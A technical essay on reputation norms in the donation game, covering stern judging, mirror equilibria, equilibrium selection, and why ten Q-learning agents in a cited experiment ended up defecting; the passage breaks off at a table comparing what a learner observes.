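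Murase and Hilbe find one exception to justified defection when they also consider norms that can change the recipient's label. If versions that differ only by swapped labels count as one, there are 524,800 such combinations of norm and action rule. Of these, 2,944 pass both tests, including a modified form of shunning. Ordinary shunning gives a good agent a 0 whenever it meets a bad partner, whatever it does, and the partner keeps its 0. In the modified form, a bad partner that is refused help gets a 1. A refusal therefore moves the bad label to the refuser instead of leaving both agents bad, and the refuser can recover by helping someone good.

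This forgiveness makes cooperation harder to sustain, because defectors can regain a good label without ever helping. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2024) varies the share of label updates that concern the donor rather than the recipient. Norms that clear a bad recipient who is refused help need b/c to exceed 1 divided by that share, so b must exceed 2c if half of the updates concern the donor, and 5c if only a fifth do. Norms that don't clear the refused recipient can work with smaller benefits, but populations that use them cooperate less when errors occur.

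### The mirror equilibrium

Because the two labels are interchangeable, Murase and Hilbe count each norm and its mirror image only once. This makes sense when a theorist chooses the norm and the action rule together. But if designers fix the norm and let the agents find their own action rules, the agents may settle on labels that mean the opposite of what the designers intended.

Cooperation is equally stable under stern judging when the labels have this opposite meaning. Suppose that every agent has the label 0 and uses rule 10. Each agent helps because it sees a 0, and helping a 0 earns a 0, so everyone keeps the label that brings help. An agent that refuses saves the cost of 1 but is labelled 1. Its next partner then refuses to help it, so it loses the benefit of 5, while the partner keeps its 0. The offender can return to 0 by helping someone labelled 0. Helping is worthwhile if γ is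 above c/b, or 0.2, which is the same condition as for discriminators.

For any norm, we can find the mirror image by swapping 0 and 1 in both the partner's label and the new label. Stern judging is the same after the swap. The other norms in the table are not, and none of them supports stable cooperation under rule 10:

- Under image scoring, helping earns a 1, which leads the next partner to refuse. Refusing earns a 0, which brings help. A defector therefore saves the cost and gets the better label too.
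- Under simple standing, an agent gets a 1 whether it helps a partner labelled 0 or refuses. It has no reason to help, and its next partner will refuse it either way.
- Under shunning and norm 0, agents who help partners labelled 0 do keep their own 0, so everyone can cooperate for a while. But an agent that refuses also keeps its 0 and still gets help, so defectors can invade.

The mirror image of simple standing is norm 8 (1000), under which an agent gets a 1 only for refusing a partner labelled 0. So rule 5 supports full and stable cooperation under norms 9 and 11, and rule 10 does so under norms 8 and 9. Stern judging (norm 9) is the only one of the sixteen norms that works with both rules, and the only one of the leading eight that the swap leaves unchanged.

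Theoretical work can miss this when it starts from a population of discriminators. *Indirect reciprocity in three types of social dilemmas* (Nakamura and Ohtsuki, 2014) calls agents who use the mirror rule "contrary" players and tests whether a few of them can invade. Under a successful norm they can't, because discriminators refuse to cooperate with them. This test doesn't show what would happen if contrary players were in the majority.

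Pacheco and colleagues attribute stern judging's success partly to its lack of ambiguity, since it prescribes one right action towards each kind of partner. Because the rule treats the two labels symmetrically, they can also swap meanings, giving a mirror equilibrium in which agents cooperate with "bad" partners and defect against "good" ones. Simple standing is more lenient towards agents who help bad partners, but it rules out this mirror equilibrium.

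### Is the result a stag hunt?

Under any of the sixteen norms, an agent's next label depends on its action and its partner's label, but not on its own old label. Its action therefore affects only its immediate cost and the help it gets in the next round. If the difference in help between labels 1 and 0 is worth less than c after discounting, the agent should always refuse. If it is worth more, the agent should help whenever helping earns the label that brings more help and refusing doesn't.

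The table shows which of the sixteen action rules are best replies to themselves, meaning that if everyone else uses the rule, an agent does best by using it too. The results are for γ above c/b and rare errors that flip labels in both directions.

| Norm | Equilibria in which everyone uses the same rule | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone bad | always defect | 0 |
| Shunning | always defect; discriminator | 0; 2 |
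| Image scoring | always defect | 0 |
| Stern judging | always defect; discriminator; mirror rule | 0; 4; 4 |
| Simple standing | always defect; discriminator | 0; 4 |

Universal defection appears in every row because labels have no value when nobody acts on them. Heller and Mohlin (2015) similarly prove that when agents in a prisoner's dilemma observe a limited amount of their partner's past behaviour, defection is evolutionarily stable however much they observe and however noisy the behaviour is.

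Simple standing fits the stag-hunt description best because it has one efficient equilibrium and one inefficient one. Shunning also has two equilibria, but the better one gives agents only half of what they could earn, even though it is stable. Discriminators have good reason to follow their rule under shunning, but they swap labels as they do under image scoring, and half of the labels end up bad.

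Stern judging, the norm that Anastassacos and colleagues impose on their learners, produces three equilibria. Discriminators always have the label 1 under this norm, and agents using the mirror rule always have 0. Each group therefore helps its own members and refuses the others:

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner uses the mirror rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 4 | 0 |
| Mirror rule | 0 | 4 |

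This is a pure coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the players care only about making the same choice. In a stag hunt, payoff dominance or risk dominance might favour one equilibrium, but here the two equilibria are equally good and equally risky, so neither criterion selects between them.

Defection can also be profitable when everyone else is willing to cooperate conditionally but they disagree about which rule to use. If half of the population uses each rule, a discriminator gives and receives help in half of its meetings and earns 2 per round. A defector is labelled 1 after refusing a partner labelled 0, and 0 after refusing a partner labelled 1. Half of its partners will help it whichever label it has, so it earns 2.5. When the future counts almost as much as the present, defecting remains the best choice unless one group's share of the population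 exceeds the other's by more than c/b, or 20 percentage points. Anastassacos and colleagues saw some of their learners split between the two rules in this way.

The two-strategy payoff table also assumes that a label reveals what kind of agent someone is. Under stern judging and simple standing, it doesn't always, because a defector who refuses a bad partner gets a 1 just as a discriminator would. Suppose a share x of the population are discriminators and the rest are defectors. All the discriminators have a 1. If H is the share of the whole population with a 1, a defector has a 1 with probability 1 − H, the chance that its last partner had a 0. This gives H = x + (1 − x)(1 − H), or

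$$H = \frac{1}{2-x}.$$

A discriminator receives bx and pays cH, while a defector receives bx(1 − H) and pays nothing. The discriminator's advantage is therefore

$$H(bx - c),$$

which is positive only if x is above c/b, or 20%. In Nowak's table the tipping share at q = 1 is zero. The difference is largest when discriminators are rare. Half of the defectors around them then have a good label, and a discriminator loses 0.5 per round by helping them. So the game is still a stag hunt even when everyone can read every label. Its payoffs also depend on the whole mixture of agents, since that mixture determines the labels, so a fixed two-by-two table can't describe it exactly.

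Unconditional cooperators are also missing from that table. Nakamura and Ohtsuki identify two ways in which norms can put them at a disadvantage. Under simple standing, helping a bad partner earns the same label as refusing, so unconditional cooperators lose payoff by helping bad partners and gain nothing in return. Under stern judging, they also lose their good label when they help a bad partner. Both losses are small when bad partners are rare. If one label in a thousand is bad, an unconditional cooperator in a population of discriminators earns about 0.001 less per round than the discriminators under simple standing and about 0.006 less under stern judging, out of a payoff of roughly 4. Random changes could easily outweigh such small differences and reduce discriminators to less than the 20% of helpful agents needed to keep defectors out.

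This differs from an ordinary stag hunt, in which cooperating with everyone is itself an equilibrium. In a reputation system, cooperation lasts only while enough agents are ready to refuse bad partners, even though they may almost never have to. Nakamura and Ohtsuki also study reputations in games that are stag hunts from the start, where labels are useful only if they make cooperation more robust against defectors. Four of the six norms that succeed there let an agent keep its good label after some refusals to cooperate with a good partner. None of the eight norms that succeed in the prisoner's dilemma allows this. Although a reputation system makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, its norm still has to remove the temptation to defect.

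Real reputations often come in degrees. Lee and colleagues let both labels and help take any value between 0 and 1, and examine whether a cooperative population resists small changes in the norm. In the simplest case, where an agent's new label doesn't depend on its old one, b/c has to exceed 1/(AB). Here A measures how strongly an agent's behaviour affects its label, and B how strongly the label affects the help it gets from others. For the leading eight, A and B are both 1, so the condition is b > c. If both were 1/2, b would have to exceed 4c. Even a norm that assigns 1 and 0 in the right cases may therefore fail to keep cooperation stable if agents respond to the labels too weakly. Stern judging has a further weakness when observers form private and conflicting opinions.

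## Which equilibrium does theory expect an adapting population to reach?

Evolutionary stability doesn't explain how a population came to use a strategy. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, discriminating and defecting are both stable, so stability alone doesn't determine which one a population will reach. Predicting a single outcome also requires assumptions about where the population starts and how agents change their behaviour, including how they make mistakes.

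### Risk dominance and basins of attraction

Nowak's threshold for risk dominance comes from comparing payoffs in a large population that is half discriminators and half defectors. A discriminator earns ½(b − c) − ½c(1 − q) on average, and a defector earns ½b(1 − q). The discriminator does better when

$$b - c - c(1-q) > b(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{2c}{b+c}.$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is one third, compared with one fifth for stability. Between these two values the efficient equilibrium exists, but an agent with no idea what others will do should defect.

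The risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction when agents imitate more successful agents. The cooperative basin contains every starting point above the tipping share.

| q | Discriminator's average in a 50/50 population | Defector's average | Share of starting points that lead to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 50% |
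| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 97% |

The threshold is higher if refusing a bad partner damages a discriminator's own label, as it does under image scoring. The tipping share is then c/(qb), so discriminators do better in a 50/50 population only if q exceeds 2c/b, or 0.4. For a learner that discounts the future, γq must exceed 0.4.

The mirror rule, under which agents help only partners labelled 0, makes defection more likely too. Suppose everyone can read every label, the future counts almost as much as the present, and agents gradually switch to whichever rule currently pays best. Under stern judging, defecting pays best whenever the shares of discriminators and mirror-rule agents differ by less than c/b. If all starting mixes of discriminators, mirror-rule agents and defectors are equally likely, 36% lead to defection and 32% lead to each of the two cooperative rules.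 Without mirror-rule agents, only 20% would lead to defection.

A large basin helps only if the population starts inside it. When designers introduce labels into a population that has always defected, the share of discriminators starts close to zero. Imitation alone then leads back to defection at any q below 1, even when 97% of starting points lead to cooperation. To reach cooperation, the population needs something besides imitation to push it over the tipping share, and the simplest candidate is chance.

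### Rare mistakes over a very long run

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, model a finite population in which successful strategies spread but agents occasionally mutate, meaning they switch strategy at random. Because mutations never stop, the population can leave any equilibrium, so Kandori and colleagues compare equilibria by the share of time the population spends in each. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if that share doesn't approach zero as mutations become very rare. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, where anyone who deviates alone does worse, they find that only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable.

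Peyton Young reached the same result in the same year with different assumptions. His players see only a sample of what earlier players did, choose the best reply to it, and sometimes make mistakes.

We can see why by counting mistakes. In a population of N agents nobody meets herself, so each of k discriminators has only k − 1 others to meet. Comparing average payoffs, discriminators do better than defectors when

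$$k > N x^* + \frac{1}{q},$$

where x* is the tipping share for a large population. With N = 100 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 25 + 2 = 27. To leave defection, 28 agents must therefore become discriminators by mistake at about the same time. To leave cooperation, 74 must become defectors. If each agent errs with a small probability μ, the chances of these events are roughly proportional to μ²⁸ and μ⁷⁴. As μ shrinks, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, and the population spends nearly all its time cooperating.

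The 1/q term hardly matters among 100 agents but can reverse the result among ten. With q = 0.4, discriminating is risk-dominant in a large population. But in a population of ten, leaving defection takes seven mistakes and leaving cooperation takes only four, so rare mistakes select defection.

These results describe the very long run, which may be too long to matter. With N = 100, q = 0.5 and a 1% chance of error per agent per period, 28 simultaneous mistakes happen about once in 4 × 10³¹ periods. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that Glenn Ellison drew attention to these waiting times in 1993, and that later work found shorter ones when a population can move through a series of neighbouring equilibria. A two-strategy reputation game has no intermediate equilibria, so its waiting time isn't shortened in this way.

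The same working paper describes a more basic objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who proved that a suitable choice of mistake rates can select any stable state. The calculation above assumes that agents err equally often in both equilibria. If cooperators err with probability μ but defectors only with probability μ³, the chance of leaving defection is proportional to μ⁸⁴ and the chance of leaving cooperation to μ⁷⁴. Leaving cooperation is then more likely, so defection is selected. Unequal rates are plausible because an agent is more likely to accidentally fail to help, for lack of time or money, than to accidentally adopt a discriminating rule.

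### Small populations that imitate

Real communities are finite and prone to error, so Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, calculate how much cooperation different norms produce in populations of 5 to 130 agents, with b = 5 and c = 1. They cover all sixteen norms that label an agent based on its action and its partner's label. Labels are public, and agents choose among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, discriminate, or use the mirror rule.

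An agent occasionally compares its average payoff with that of another agent and copies the other's rule with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta f}},$$

where Δf is the other agent's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of selection. They set β to 1, so an agent copies someone who earns 1 more than it does about 73% of the time, and can also copy someone who earns less. This randomness can carry a new rule through a stage at which it is still losing.

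New rules appear so rarely that at most two are present at once. For each pair of rules, Santos and colleagues work out how the labels settle, then each rule's payoff, and then the probability that a rule used by a single newcomer takes over the population. These probabilities determine how much time the population spends using each rule. The norm's cooperation index is the average rate of helping, weighted by those times.

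| Norm | Cooperation | What happens in a population of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Highest at every population size | About half the time all agents discriminate, and about half the time all use the mirror rule |
| Simple standing | Lower, but approaches stern judging in large populations | Defectors often replace unconditional cooperators and mirror-rule agents |
| Shunning | Low | Discriminators persist, but most of them have bad labels |
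| Image scoring | Generally the lowest of the four, except in very small populations | Defectors dominate |

Most of the other norms produce almost no cooperation. Under the first three norms in the table, discriminators can resist every other rule, but these norms produce very different amounts of cooperation.

Here the mirror rule helps cooperation, although it enlarged the basin of defection earlier. New rules arrive one at a time, so the population seldom splits between the two meanings of the labels, and it cooperates under either meaning.

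Errors also have mixed effects. Simple standing produces more cooperation when agents sometimes fail to give help or observers sometimes assign the wrong label, because the resulting bad labels give discriminators an advantage over agents that help everyone. But cooperation falls under every norm when donors or observers misread an existing label. Stern judging remains the best of the four norms for all three kinds of error. Santos, Pacheco and Santos, in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, extend the approach to recipients who must give up some payoff to report what a donor did. In that case, only stern judging and simple standing sustain cooperation, and only if the loss is small and donors can predict fairly accurately who will report.

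### How much cooperation should ten agents reach?

Anastassacos and colleagues use the 2016 model as a benchmark for their learners. They cite it as predicting that about ten agents will reach up to 75% cooperation under stern judging at b/c = 5, but shortly afterwards give the figure as 70%. The article by Santos and colleagues plots cooperation against population size, and its text gives no percentage for ten agents.

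In the article's standard settings, 8% of intended help fails, and labels are assigned wrongly 1% of the time and misread 1% of the time. From the article's equations, we calculate that in a population of only discriminators, about 90% of labels are good and agents help in about 82% of encounters. The mirror rule gives the same result with the labels reversed.

A population of ten agents leaves the all-defector state much more easily than the all-discriminator state. Discriminators earn less than defectors until there are four of them, but a lone discriminator's rule still spreads to all nine defectors about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for a newcomer that earned the same as everyone else. A lone defector's rule spreads to nine discriminators only about once in 4,000 attempts.

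Unconditional cooperators are a greater danger. A single one has about a 1 in 250 chance of taking over a population of discriminators, and a defector that then arrives has a 76% chance of taking over. About nine in ten shifts to defection happen this way. Even so, the population spends about 98% of its time using one of the two conditional rules, and the cooperation index is about 81%.

The quoted range of 70–75% is therefore somewhat lower than the equations imply, but imitation should still produce mostly cooperation. The range doesn't directly predict how Q-learners will behave. Imitators choose among complete rules, and the model averages over unlimited time, so its result doesn't depend on where the population starts. Experiments run for a limited time, so their results can depend on where the learners start.

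### How sampling noise moves learners

Individual learners can leave an equilibrium without mutation. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action from a limited number of experiences, and an unrepresentative sample can make the worse action look better. Geng and colleagues study learners that update their estimates from the average of a batch of B experiences. The random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√B, much as they shrink in proportion to 1/√N in a population of N imitators.

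Their formulas apply to a one-shot stag hunt with R > T > P > S. To make the problem manageable, they let a learner play against an independent copy of its own current policy. Its behaviour then depends on one number, the estimated value of cooperating minus that of defecting. Both copies usually cooperate when this number is positive and usually defect when it is negative. If exploration is rare (ε is small) but each batch still contains many exploratory actions (Bε is large), the rates of switching are approximately

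$$\lambda_{C\to D} \asymp \exp\!\left[-\frac{B(R-T)^2}{\alpha(T-P)^2}\right]$$

$$\lambda_{D\to C} \asymp \exp\!\left[-\frac{B(P-S)^2}{\alpha(R-S)^2}\right]$$

The first formula gives the rate of leaving cooperation, and the second gives the rate of leaving defection. The symbol ≍ means that the formulas omit factors that change more slowly than the leading exponential part.

The second formula is easier to understand if we follow a learner that currently defects. On average, it estimates that defecting pays P − S more than cooperating, so it switches to cooperating only if its estimates are off by at least that much. It tries cooperation about Bε/2 times per batch. Most attempts earn S, but with probability ε/2 the copy is also trying cooperation, and the attempt earns R. The average payoff from cooperating therefore has a variance of about (ε/2)(R − S)² divided by Bε/2, which is (R − S)²/B.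 The exploration rate cancels out because exploring less means fewer attempts, which raises the variance, but also a smaller chance of earning R on each attempt, which lowers it.

The learner moves its estimate only a fraction α of the way towards each new average, which smooths the fluctuations and leaves the estimate with a variance of about α(R − S)²/(2B). For a roughly normal distribution, the chance of an error as large as P − S scales roughly as exp[−(P − S)²/(2 × variance)], which gives the formula. The same argument gives the first formula for a learner that cooperates and occasionally tries defection.

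For example, with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1), the exponent is −B/(16α) for leaving defection and −4B/α for leaving cooperation. With α = 0.1 and B = 64, the leading factor for leaving defection is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Halving the batch to 32 raises it to e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Doubling α to 0.2 instead has the same effect, because the exponent depends only on B/α. The factor for leaving cooperation is far smaller in every case, so a learner that leaves defection is very unlikely to return.

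These factors show how strongly batch size and learning rate matter, but they aren't waiting times. They are also less accurate when exploration is common. At ε = 0.1, the more complete formula in the supplement to Geng and colleagues' paper changes the two exponents from −0.0625B/α and −4B/α to about −0.047B/α and −1.96B/α. In their simulations with these payoffs and this exploration rate, learners that begin by defecting switch to cooperation sooner with smaller batches and keep defecting with large ones, which agrees with the main prediction.

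Geng and colleagues point out that learners leave defection more readily than cooperation whenever cooperation is risk-dominant, which seems to match the results for rare mutations. But their formulas imply something stronger. Leaving defection is easier whenever

$$(R-T)(R-S) > (P-S)(T-P).$$

The condition always holds when cooperation is risk-dominant, because R − S is always larger than T − P, but it can also hold when cooperation isn't. In Aumann's stag hunt, with payoffs of 9, 0, 8 and 7, the left-hand side is 9 and the right-hand side is 7. Sampling noise therefore favours cooperation, whereas rare mutations favour hare, the risk-dominant choice. A learner that hunts hare is easily misled when it tries stag, because it gets either 0 or 9. Results vary much less for a stag hunter that tries hare, which gets 8 or 7. Bergin and Lipman warned about this kind of dependence on the source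 of error.

If we applied this to the payoffs in Nowak's table and assumed that learners chose between discriminating and defecting as complete strategies, sampling noise would favour cooperation once q exceeded about 0.30 instead of 0.33. The difference is small, and Q-learners don't face that choice, because they learn separately how to treat each label.

A learner that plays against a copy of itself also escapes defection too easily. If a lucky run leads it to cooperate, the copy switches at the same moment, so the learner's next results support cooperating. In a population of separate learners, one that switches by chance still meets nine defectors, and its next batch will probably show that cooperating scores worse.

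### Noise between two learners who remember each other

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) avoids this simplification by simulating two separate learners. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and can see what both of them did in the previous round, so the model has direct reciprocity but no labels. The algorithm closely resembles Q-learning but values the next situation by the agent's average behaviour there instead of its best action.

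Three pairs of strategies can be stable. In the first, both agents always defect, and this is stable for any discount factor and exploration rate. In the second, both use Grim Trigger, which here means cooperating only after a round of mutual cooperation, but exploratory defections soon end their cooperation. In the third, both use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which means cooperating after any round in which both made the same choice. After a mistake, they defect together once and then return to cooperation, so this is the only robustly cooperative equilibrium.

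Without noise, when each agent updates from exact averages, agents that start with random estimates reach the cooperative equilibrium (Win-Stay, Lose-Shift) in at most 40–50% of cases, and only if the learning and exploration rates are both below about 0.1. Learning from finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds adds noise and raises the share to over 80%. The noise doesn't change which equilibria exist, but over time pairs leave the other two and collect in the cooperative one, probably because it is the hardest to leave.

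This supports the idea that fluctuations select among equilibria, but Barfuss and Meylahn find no consistent effect of batch size across batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, so smaller batches are not always better. Batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds combine high cooperation with fast learning when the learning and exploration rates are 0.1 or 0.2, while an exploration rate of 0.3 leads to little cooperation. They leave a formal theory of the fluctuations to later work. Geng and colleagues' formulas provide one for a one-shot game with two actions, but not for a game with memory.

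Time limits matter for learners as they do for mutating populations. The version that updates after every round also ends up cooperating almost always, but it needs around a million rounds, about ten times as many as the batch version. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that some earlier experiments found little cooperation between learners partly because they stopped too soon. A reputation system may need even longer, because a pair can escape defection when both agents change together, while a population can escape only when enough agents change to make a good label worth having.

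## What happened when Q-learning agents were given a working reputation rule?

Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether the evolutionary predictions hold when agents learn from their own rewards instead of copying each other. They imposed stern judging, the norm that does best among imitators, and let ten Q-learners learn how to treat agents with each reputation label. When help was worth five times what the helper gave up, the learners ended up defecting against everyone.

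### The design

A central observer judged every encounter by norm 9, so the agents couldn't disagree about anyone's label and only had to learn when to help.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 10, all learning |
| Norm | stern judging, with norm 0 (everyone bad) for comparison |
| Chance that an error flips a new label | 0.001 |
| Cost c | 1 |
| Benefit b | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 |
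| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Exploration rate ε | 0.1 throughout |
| Length of a run | 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters |
| Runs for each combination | 20, with different random numbers |

Each agent stored its experiences during an episode, updated its Q-table from them, and cleared them before the next episode so that it wouldn't learn from behaviour the others had since given up. The exploration rate stayed at 0.1 because an agent that stops testing alternatives can't detect when the others change.

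It is unclear how much experience each agent gets, because the article calls the 200 units "rounds" in one place and "random encounters in the population" in another. Each agent has 2 million experiences over a run if it plays in all 200 rounds of every episode, but about 400,000, or 40 per episode, if 200 pairs meet in turn. Anastassacos and colleagues also do not give the starting Q-values.

These settings ought to favour cooperation. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the next round almost as important as this one, and everyone can read every label. Exploration weakens the incentive a little, because each agent does the opposite of what it intends in 5% of encounters. If the other nine agents are discriminators, a good label therefore brings help 95% of the time and a bad label 5% of the time. Leaving out the tiny label error, helping a good partner beats refusing by

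$$\gamma b(1-\varepsilon) - c,$$

which is 0.78 when b = 2, 3.5 when b = 5 and 7.9 when b = 10. So the efficient equilibrium exists at all three benefits, and an agent that has reached it has good reason to stay.

### How they measured cooperation

Anastassacos and colleagues recorded the population's average reward over the last half of the episodes and expressed it as a share of the maximum that cooperation could yield. In the donation game, this share equals the rate of helping, because each act of help takes c from one agent and gives b to another, adding b − c to the total. With b = 5, an average reward of 1 per round means agents helped a quarter of the time.

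Because of exploration, agents that all intend to defect still help 5% of the time. If all ten are discriminators, their exploratory mistakes leave about 95% of labels good, and they help in about 90% of encounters. This measure can therefore range from 5% to about 90%, so a result of 10% is close to the bottom.

The measure doesn't show who helps whom, so ten agents that each help at random 40% of the time can score the same as a population that cooperates fully in some runs and not at all in others.

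### The results

Cooperation failed with b = 2 and b = 5. Norm 0 gives agents no reason to help, so any helping under it comes from exploration or faulty estimates. At b = 5, stern judging produced about as much helping as norm 0, so the learners gained almost nothing from a norm that could have raised their average reward from nearly 0 to about 3.6.

Only at b = 10 did the norm make a visible difference, and cooperation still reached only about 40%.

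The same article reports a longer run of the b = 5 case, as the control for a later experiment in which some agents have fixed strategies. With no fixed agents, cooperation was again about 10% under both norms, even though these runs lasted 50,000 episodes. Every agent had learned rule 0, always defect. The agents helped each other fairly often at first, but then stopped. Their average reward started at about 2.5, which corresponds to helping a little over 60% of the time, and quickly dropped to around zero.

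The 40% at b = 10 is harder to interpret because it is an average over 20 runs, and two different patterns could produce it. About 8 runs may have ended in full cooperation and the rest in full defection, which would mean that the learners can reach the efficient equilibrium but often miss it. In that case, 20 runs would be a small enough sample that the true long-run average could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Or all 20 runs may have hovered around 40%, with agents divided over which label to help, which would mean that the learners never quite reach the efficient equilibrium.

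### Beside the evolutionary prediction

Anastassacos and colleagues compare the roughly 10% cooperation among their learners at b = 5 with the 70–75% they take from the imitation model of Santos and colleagues. Errors can't explain a gap this large, because the errors in that model limit discriminators to about 82% cooperation, whereas the learners could have reached 90%.

However, the article isn't consistent about the prediction. According to a written description of its main bar chart, stability analysis predicts no cooperation at b = 2 and b = 5, and nearly 100% cooperation at b = 10. That can't be right for stability in the usual sense, since discriminators under stern judging are stable at all three benefits. The main text is closer to what the theory implies.

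They conclude that there is "a gap between social and individual learning", and that evolutionary models tend to overestimate how much cooperation a reputation system will bring. The first claim goes further than the evidence, because the imitation model and the experiment differ in more than how agents learn. A direct test would put imitators and Q-learners in the same environment, with the same starting behaviour and number of rounds, but the article doesn't include one. The second claim is safer as a practical warning, because a designer who relied on the 70–75% figure would have badly overestimated how much these agents cooperate.

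Later work sometimes overstates this result. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that cooperation couldn't arise from scratch without fixed agents or an added reward. That is true at b = 5 but not quite true at b = 10.

### Why the learners defected, according to the article

Anastassacos and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium of the game even under a good norm. They add that the agents' behaviour is volatile early on, so an agent can infer little from it about the strategies the others will settle on. Each agent also learns as if the others won't change their behaviour, which makes defection look better than it would if the agent could foresee those changes.

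For the first point they cite *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), which trained pairs of independent learners on a stag hunt. The payoff was 2 for hunting together and always 1 for foraging for mushrooms, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. When the payoff for hunting alone was low enough, the pairs ended up foraging. In that case, a little doubt about whether the partner will hunt makes foraging the better choice, and an agent that forages gives its partner more reason for doubt, so the pair moves to the safe equilibrium in which both forage.

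The comparison is limited, though, because the games can differ in which equilibrium is risk-dominant. With Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoffs, foraging is risk-dominant whenever the payoff for hunting alone is below 0. In the reputation game with b = 5, cooperation is risk-dominant, because an agent surrounded by discriminators and defectors does better by discriminating once three of the other nine are discriminators. The learners still lost cooperation. The existence of a bad equilibrium explains how they could end up there, but not why they nearly always did.

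Their volatile early behaviour may explain more, because under stern judging the labels have no agreed meaning at the start. Suppose each agent is equally likely to begin as an unconditional cooperator, a defector, a discriminator or a mirror-rule agent. The first two treat both labels alike. A label is therefore worth something only if discriminators outnumber mirror-rule agents, or the reverse. If the difference between the two groups among an agent's nine potential partners is d, earning the better label repays the cost of helping when

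$$\gamma b(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{d}{9} > c.$$

| Benefit b (c = 1) | Difference d needed | Chance of it with random starting rules | Cooperation in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1% | close to none |
| 5 | 3 | 24% | about 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 48% | about 40% |

Most random starts therefore give the agents no reason to care about labels, even though half of the encounters involve help. This is consistent with a population that helps often at first and then stops. It may also explain why a benefit of 10 did better than one of 5. But the explanation is rough, because it assumes starting rules that the article doesn't specify. It is also incomplete, since at b = 5 about five of the 20 runs should have started with labels worth having, but there is no sign in the learned rules that any of these ended in cooperation.

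An agent that treats the others' behaviour as fixed will refuse to help among nine defectors but will help among nine discriminators. It won't accept losses now in the hope of changing what the others do. Since it follows whatever the population is already doing, this part of the explanation depends on the previous one. The learners follow each other into defection because their early behaviour gives them no better pattern to follow.

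### What the experiment doesn't separate

The article's section title, "Convergence to Inefficient Equilibria", implies a coordination failure, in which the agents could have cooperated stably but settled on the wrong equilibrium. This is one of at least three possible causes, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The first is the game itself, which has competing equilibria and interchangeable labels. If this were the whole cause, learners whose initial Q-values made them discriminators should keep cooperating. Anastassacos and colleagues don't report a run that starts this way.

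The algorithm is another possible explanation. The experiments used one form of Q-learning with one learning rate, one exploration rate and one discount factor. The paper also doesn't say how many updates an agent made from its stored experiences, or in what order. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports that both the algorithm and what the agents observe are crucial to whether reputations work.

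It is unclear what the agents in the 2021 article observed. The article describes the learner's state as its opponent's reputation, which gives a Q-table with four entries. But its table of action rules specifies an action for each combination of the agent's own reputation and its opponent's. A learner would need eight entries to represent all sixteen of those rules. With four, it can represent only rules 0, 5, 10 and 15, the same four that the imitating agents in the work of Santos and colleagues choose among.

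Under stern judging, the best action depends only on the partner's label, but an agent may still need to know its own label to learn well. The benefit of a good label arrives one round later, so the Q-learning update can credit it to an action only through the estimated value of the next situation. If the agent's own label is part of the situation, helping a good partner leads to a situation in which the agent can expect more help. That situation gains a higher estimated value, and the update passes part of that value back to helping.

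If the agent sees only its partner's label, its action has no effect on what it sees next, because that is the next partner's label. The next situation therefore has the same expected value whether the agent helps or refuses. The help it receives this round depends on its action in the previous round. As long as everyone's behaviour is steady, the two current actions differ only in cost, and helping scores exactly 1 lower. The same is true in a donation game with no labels, and it holds for every benefit, norm and discount factor, even when all nine partners are discriminators.

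If the description of the learner is taken literally, defection is the expected outcome whether or not the agents can coordinate. Increasing b from 5 to 10 shouldn't change this, yet cooperation rose to 40%. The same article also reports that learners adopt the discriminator's rule once two of the ten agents follow it permanently. Perhaps the learners could see their own labels after all. Or, because their estimates lag behind changes in behaviour, they may have associated helping with the better rewards of more cooperative periods. The learned rules don't show which explanation is right. Only rules 0, 5 and 10 appear in the article's charts, and all three ignore the agent's own label. A four-entry table would require this, but an agent with eight entries could have learned the same rules.

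## Why did those learners end in defection, and when do others escape it?

The ten learners may have defected because of a coordination failure, settling on the wrong equilibrium. Or they may have failed at credit assignment: a learner that can't connect the help it receives with the earlier action that led to it keeps refusing to help, even when everyone around it rewards a good label. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the defection to a coordination failure. Chiva Gil calls their findings pessimistic and puts more weight on the learning algorithm and on what the agents can observe.

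### What a learner misses when it can't see its own label

If a Q-learner sees only its partner's label, its Q-value for helping should be c lower than its Q-value for refusing, because its action doesn't affect what it sees next. This is a deduction from the Q-learning update that Anastassacos and colleagues neither make nor test. An example is one learner among nine fixed discriminators under stern judging, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The discriminators all have the label 1, and the learner starts with it too.

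| Learner's action | If it sees both labels | If it sees only its partner's label |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | earns 4, then sees "me 1, partner 1" | earns 4, then sees "partner 1" |
| Refuses | earns 5, then sees "me 0, partner 1" | earns 5, then sees "partner 1" |

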